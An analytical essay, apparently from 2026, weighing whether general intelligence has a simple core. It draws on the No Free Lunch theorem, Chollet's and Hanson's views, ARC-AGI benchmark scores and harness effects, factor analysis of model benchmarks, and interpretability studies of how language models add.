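Some people think that a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, rules out general intelligence. According to the theorem, any two optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose, for example, that two players are guessing the last digit of a three-digit string of zeros and ones. One always predicts that it will match the second digit, and the other always predicts that it will differ. Of the eight possible strings, the first player is right about 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the second is right about the other four. No strategy can do better, because each pair of opening digits is followed by a 0 in one string and a 1 in another.

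The standard reply is that this average gives every possible problem the same weight, but our world is regular. If digits usually repeat, the first player wins. Chollet makes this reply himself, noting that the laws of physics make the universe a specialized environment. Yudkowsky's proposed core of intelligence also depends on structure in the world. So the two can agree that a learner needs assumptions and still disagree about how wide a range of problems human assumptions suit.

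Some of the assumptions on Chollet's list are very broad, such as that events have causes, that space and time are continuous, and that complicated things consist of parts with smaller parts. He says that such priors, which govern how people learn, simply *are* intelligence. These broad assumptions would be useful almost anywhere, and a compact set of them would look a lot like Yudkowsky's core. A talent for reading flat maps is useful in far fewer settings. How close Chollet is to Yudkowsky depends on how much of human success comes from the broad assumptions.

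Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, took a harder line on a podcast in December 2025. He said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS", The Decoder reported. He argued that the term really refers to human-level intelligence, which only appears general. Chollet had already suggested that one reason for this illusion is that people design intelligence tests and leave out the tasks that no human can do.

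LeCun must be right in one sense. A hundred yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. Almost every rule that assigns an answer to each combination has no pattern, so describing it takes nearly as much space as listing all the answers, which is more than a brain could store.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder, he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence and wrote that brains "are in fact extremely general". Hassabis has the stronger argument, because a system can be general without learning patternless rules, which hardly anybody needs. But his reply doesn't support the idea that general intelligence has a simple core, since in the same sentence he called brains "the most exquisite and complex phenomena we know of in the universe".

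The disagreement is partly about words. LeCun and his co-authors have since proposed replacing AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". According to The Decoder (2026), he has also endorsed the idea, which he credits to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know", which is close to Chollet's definition. It is also possible to believe that brains are general without thinking that AGI is near. A month after the exchange, Hassabis said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026), though he sounded more confident later that year.

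### A short program with a large knowledge base

Chollet doubts that intelligence can be universal, but he doesn't seem to doubt that it can be compact. His March 2026 interview, Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, has a chapter called "Could AGI Fit in 10,000 Lines of Code?" According to a written summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, he suggested that AGI could be a program of under 10,000 lines working on a large knowledge base, rather like the scientific method. By comparison, a web browser has tens of millions of lines.

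This is close to Sutton's view that the learning procedure is short but the learned contents are enormous. But Chollet argued in 2019 that developers should hard-code the basic human assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space, whereas Sutton thinks a system should discover such things for itself. Chollet also thinks that scaling up deep learning is producing results but is an inefficient route to AGI.

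Chollet's company, Ndea, wants to build a system that finds short programs to fit data. Suppose the data are the distances a stone has fallen after one, two, three and four seconds, which are about 5, 20, 45 and 80 metres. A neural network would adjust its parameters until its curve passed close to these points, but the curve might be badly wrong at ten seconds. Ndea's system would look for a program such as "five times the time squared", which gives 500 metres at ten seconds (ignoring air resistance). Summify reports that Chollet expects such programs to need less data and to generalize better.

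The approach relies on the principle of minimum description length, by which the best program has the smallest sum of its own length and the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. For example, 1,000 measurements might take 10,000 bits to write out in full. A 50-bit formula that leaves two bits of correction per measurement reduces the total to 2,050 bits. A 3,000-bit formula that leaves only one bit of correction per measurement gives a total of 4,000 bits, so the shorter formula is better by this measure even though it fits the data less closely.

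Finding the program is the hard part. Gradient descent can improve a network little by little, but changing one symbol in a program can ruin it. There are also too many candidates to try them all, since an alphabet of 20 symbols allows about ten trillion strings of length ten. Ndea hopes to replace gradient descent with a method it calls "symbolic descent". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes an earlier plan, in which deep learning would guide the search and the system would build up a library of reusable pieces. Chollet puts the chance of success at about 10 to 15%. A small independent project by Case and Danger gives some encouragement. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, they report solving 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by searching for short programs without a neural network.

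Chollet argued in 2019 that finding the simplest program consistent with past data isn't intelligence. In his example, the point −0.75 on a number line is labeled "false" and the point 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right.

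The two positions are compatible if the system measures a program's length relative to what it already knows. A learner that had seen many similar tasks might have "copy the nearest" as a single command, which would make the better program short. But then much of the system's power would come from its knowledge base, and the small size of the code would be a poor guide to how hard AGI is to build.

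### Hanson and the value of content

The economist Robin Hanson is skeptical that general intelligence has a compact core at all. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. One of Hanson's main examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build still better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals.

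Engelbart had many of the key ideas long before others did. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped much. He thought most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

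He took a similar view of minds. In a post called "I Heart Cyc", he praised Douglas Lenat's project to build an AI from a vast database of logically connected facts. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project didn't have enough "recursivity", meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought recursivity, together with the way self-improvement compounds, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A better text editor saves its designer time but leaves the designer's brain as it was. This is a plausible account of why some improvements compound, but it doesn't show that the system being improved is simple. A big collection of specialized tools could also improve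 itself if enough of the tools helped to make one another.

Hanson was wrong about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, lists Cyc's prospects among the relatively easy predictions to judge and puts Yudkowsky on the side that called Cyc unpromising. Language models learned far more from ordinary text than Lenat's team could enter by hand. Hanson's broader claim, that a system needs to know a lot before it can learn quickly, has held up better. Even DeepSeek's experiment with learning by trial and error started from a pretrained model.

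Hanson later argued that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, according to a summary by the research group AI Impacts. Most of the value in ordinary technology comes from specialized tools, and he sees no reason for intelligence to be different. Organisms and industries improve through many small changes, though academics often reduce their subjects to a few simple essences. He also thinks that research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain rather than a new architecture.

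Both arguments leave the question open. Several modest improvements could all have been made to one general learner. And although most tools are specialized, the same person can learn to use a hammer or a spreadsheet and then invent something better. Hanson would need to show that this ability is a collection of narrower ones.

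## Tests on new tasks, benchmark correlations and model internals

If a compact mechanism lets a system do many unrelated things, the system should handle new kinds of task without special training. A system that relies on many narrower skills should instead do badly on unfamiliar kinds of test until its developers train it for them. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure how well AI systems handle new tasks.

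### Puzzles and games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed green outline with yellow and leave outlines with a gap empty. Each puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can look up the answer, and the examples are far too few to train a network in the usual way. The rules rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and symmetry. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need about 30 seconds for one of these puzzles and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have the same format but combine several rules.

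ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes the ability to click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also checked that the games were different enough. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. So a system that does well on all the games can't be reusing one ready-made solution, though it could be reusing a method for working out the rules.

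Solving a level slowly earns very little. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a game-playing agent, gives the formula for each game:

score = Σ l · min(1.15, (h/a)²) / Σ l

Here l is the level number, h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system used. The top sum covers the levels the system completed and the bottom sum covers all of them. A further rule stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by using few actions on others. In a game with six levels, the bottom sum is 21. A system that completes the first four levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 10/21 × 1/4, or about 12%. One that completes all six with ten times as many actions scores 1%, so a system can score very low even if it completes every level.

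### Scores from 2020 to 2026

Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, and their losses fell as the scaling laws predicted, but scores on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", although o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

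Scores fell when the puzzles got harder. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists a version of o3 that solved 53% of the old puzzles in May 2025 but only 3.0% of the new ones, a score the benchmark's designers regard as noise. The table below shows later scores for the best model in each family. It has two columns for ARC-AGI-3 because the score depends on the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

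| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | – | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. After reviewing 160 attempts, the organisation named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% in an adapter run and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

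Scores fell almost to zero on each new test, as one would expect from a collection of narrow skills. But some of the drop was deliberate, since ARC-AGI-2 left out puzzles that a brute-force search could solve. Scores also rose sooner on each new test, after about five years on ARC-AGI-1, little more than one on ARC-AGI-2 and six months on ARC-AGI-3. This may be because models were acquiring something general, or because developers got better at preparing them for ARC.

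Some evidence suggests that developers prepared their models for the ARC puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt didn't mention them. *ARC-AGI-3* also points out that a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. Chollet had predicted that a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 "in about a year", depending on how much developers targeted it. In a post quoted by a Hacker News commenter, he wrote that Astra's progress was "about 2x faster than I anticipated".

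A model can also do well on the puzzles and badly on the games. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 72.4% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% and 2.6%. If both tests measured the same ability, models so close on the first should not be 70 points apart on the second. But the page doesn't list the harness used for each score, and differences in harness could account for much of the gap.

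### What the harness adds

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argues that the original harness hid much of what the company's models could do. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized long histories, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

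Neither change told the model anything about the games, and human players can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems fair to credit the improvement to the model. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is more critical, but one of its figures supports this view. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result with the standard harness. For these games, remembering earlier conclusions apparently matters more than thinking longer about each move. Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. ARC Prize's results page still lists Astra's higher score.

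Other harnesses supply more of the method. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a score of 85.1% on the public games for an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had to make a prediction with every batch of actions, so each batch was a small experiment, and it could write code to simulate the game. An earlier system used six specialized agents, with 1,821 lines of instructions and a 4,690-line program for checking their theories against past moves. The new one has a single agent and a 50-line guide. This suggests that a good method for investigating an unknown game can be short, although general features of NVIDIA's software now do much of what the old code did.

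*Continual-ARC* (2026) describes a similar effect with the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A harness raised the share of levels it solved from 25.8% to 65.8%, and erasing what the harness had stored made no difference. The improvement came from "its way of playing, not what it keeps". If general intelligence has a simple core, we would expect to see this kind of behavior, in which one method works on game after game without accumulated notes.

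*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), a competition entry from December, reports public leaderboard scores of 87.2% on the puzzles and 75.6% on the games, using an openly available model on limited hardware. It attributes top performance to "many complementary design, inference and training choices", which seems to support the opposite view. But a lot of those choices were ways to fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto a few processors, an engineering problem any large model would have. The way the agents play is easy to describe. They test a guess with a few actions and write down which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out.

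Much smaller systems can also solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's program, which uses no neural network, needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with 24%, the combined system scored 31.5%, so the two methods solved partly different puzzles. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, later scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. These results show that some of the puzzles require very little knowledge. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Case and Danger wrote their program's basic pattern-matchers by hand, and neither it nor the small network can do much else.

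### How ARC Prize and Marcus read the results

ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems. ARC Prize was also struck that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This looks like one general habit applied to many games, though a habit visible in a model's notes could still depend on thousands of separate skills.

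The result also challenges a claim ARC Prize made in the spring. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, works only where a model already has enough knowledge of the domain and developers can check answers automatically. The games require almost no outside knowledge, yet Astra mastered them. A defender of the claim could reply that games are easy to generate and score, so developers could have trained Astra on thousands of similar ones.

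Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model was building symbolic models of the world, an approach he had recommended for years. But he warned in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that "what we don't know is how robust that capability is." He expected many failures on open-ended tasks and was disappointed that outsiders knew so little about how the system worked.

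### Do benchmark scores rise together?

If one mechanism produces many skills, a model that is better than others at one task should usually be better at the rest. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for this pattern in people. The method checks whether a single hidden quantity could explain the correlations between test scores.

Suppose a few hundred models take tests in mathematics, coding and reading. The correlation is 0.72 between mathematics and coding, 0.63 between mathematics and reading, and 0.56 between coding and reading. Factor analysis gives each test a "loading", its correlation with a hidden factor. If that factor is all the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading fit all three correlations exactly. For example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring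 a loading gives the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, an average of about 65%.

Real models show an even stronger pattern. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that one factor explained 85% of the variation across 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used a related method and put the figure at nearly 80%. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI also found a dominant general component. It called the next component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to be good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

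A general factor doesn't have to come from a general mechanism, because many unrelated abilities can also produce one, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. If there are 1,000 independent, equally important skills and each test draws on 600 of them at random, any two tests will share about 360 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 360/600, or 0.6. In a factor analysis, a single factor will then explain about 60% of the variation in scores, even though the skills are unrelated. Separate skills can add up to a smooth scaling law in much the same way.

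Differences in scale make correlations between benchmarks harder to interpret. In a group of children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but this doesn't mean they share a mechanism. Leaderboards similarly mix small models with large ones. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A developer with a bigger budget can also buy more data on every subject. Most developers train on much of the same internet text and aim for the same well-known benchmarks.

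Training a model on one subject and seeing what else improves is more informative than a correlation between benchmarks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models that had extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. The researchers then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, generalized well to other subjects, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at them. So the training method affects whether a model acquires something general, and the results give some support to a shared mechanism for reasoning.

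### How language models add

The most direct way to look for a core is to examine a network's internals. Yudkowsky used arithmetic as his example, contrasting a memorized table of sums with machinery that really adds. Researchers have now examined how language models add and found something between the two.

Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced arithmetic in several medium-sized models to a small set of neurons. Each neuron followed a narrow rule, such as making some answers more likely when one of the numbers fell within a certain range. For 41 + 37, one rule might favour answers between 70 and 85 and another might favour answers ending in 8. Only 78 satisfies both. The researchers concluded that this "bag of heuristics" produced most of the models' correct answers, with no general procedure for addition.

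*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied similar models and found a simpler method. The models represented numbers partly as positions on circles, like hands on several clocks. On a clock with ten marks, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. To add 36 and 59, the hand turns 216 degrees for the 6 and 324 degrees for the 9. The total is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, so the hand points to 5, the correct last digit. A clock with a hundred marks gives 95. One short rule, adding the angles, works for every pair of numbers. The two accounts may overlap, since a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 could be responding to one position on a clock.

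In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a total ending in 5, and together they produced 95. The second pathway resembles a memorized table, but a table of last digits needs only 100 entries and helps with sums of any size. The model also used it outside arithmetic problems, for example to predict the year of a journal article from the volume number. Changing one entry would therefore corrupt many answers, as Yudkowsky would expect, but leave most intact.

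None of this reveals a mechanism that addition shares with legal reasoning or biology, which is what a simple core would require. The nearest evidence is that many of the same internal features were active when Lindsey's team asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, so larger networks may rely more on common parts. But sharing concepts between languages doesn't show that a model solves different kinds of problems in the same way, and the team's methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. All the models in these studies are also far weaker than Astra.
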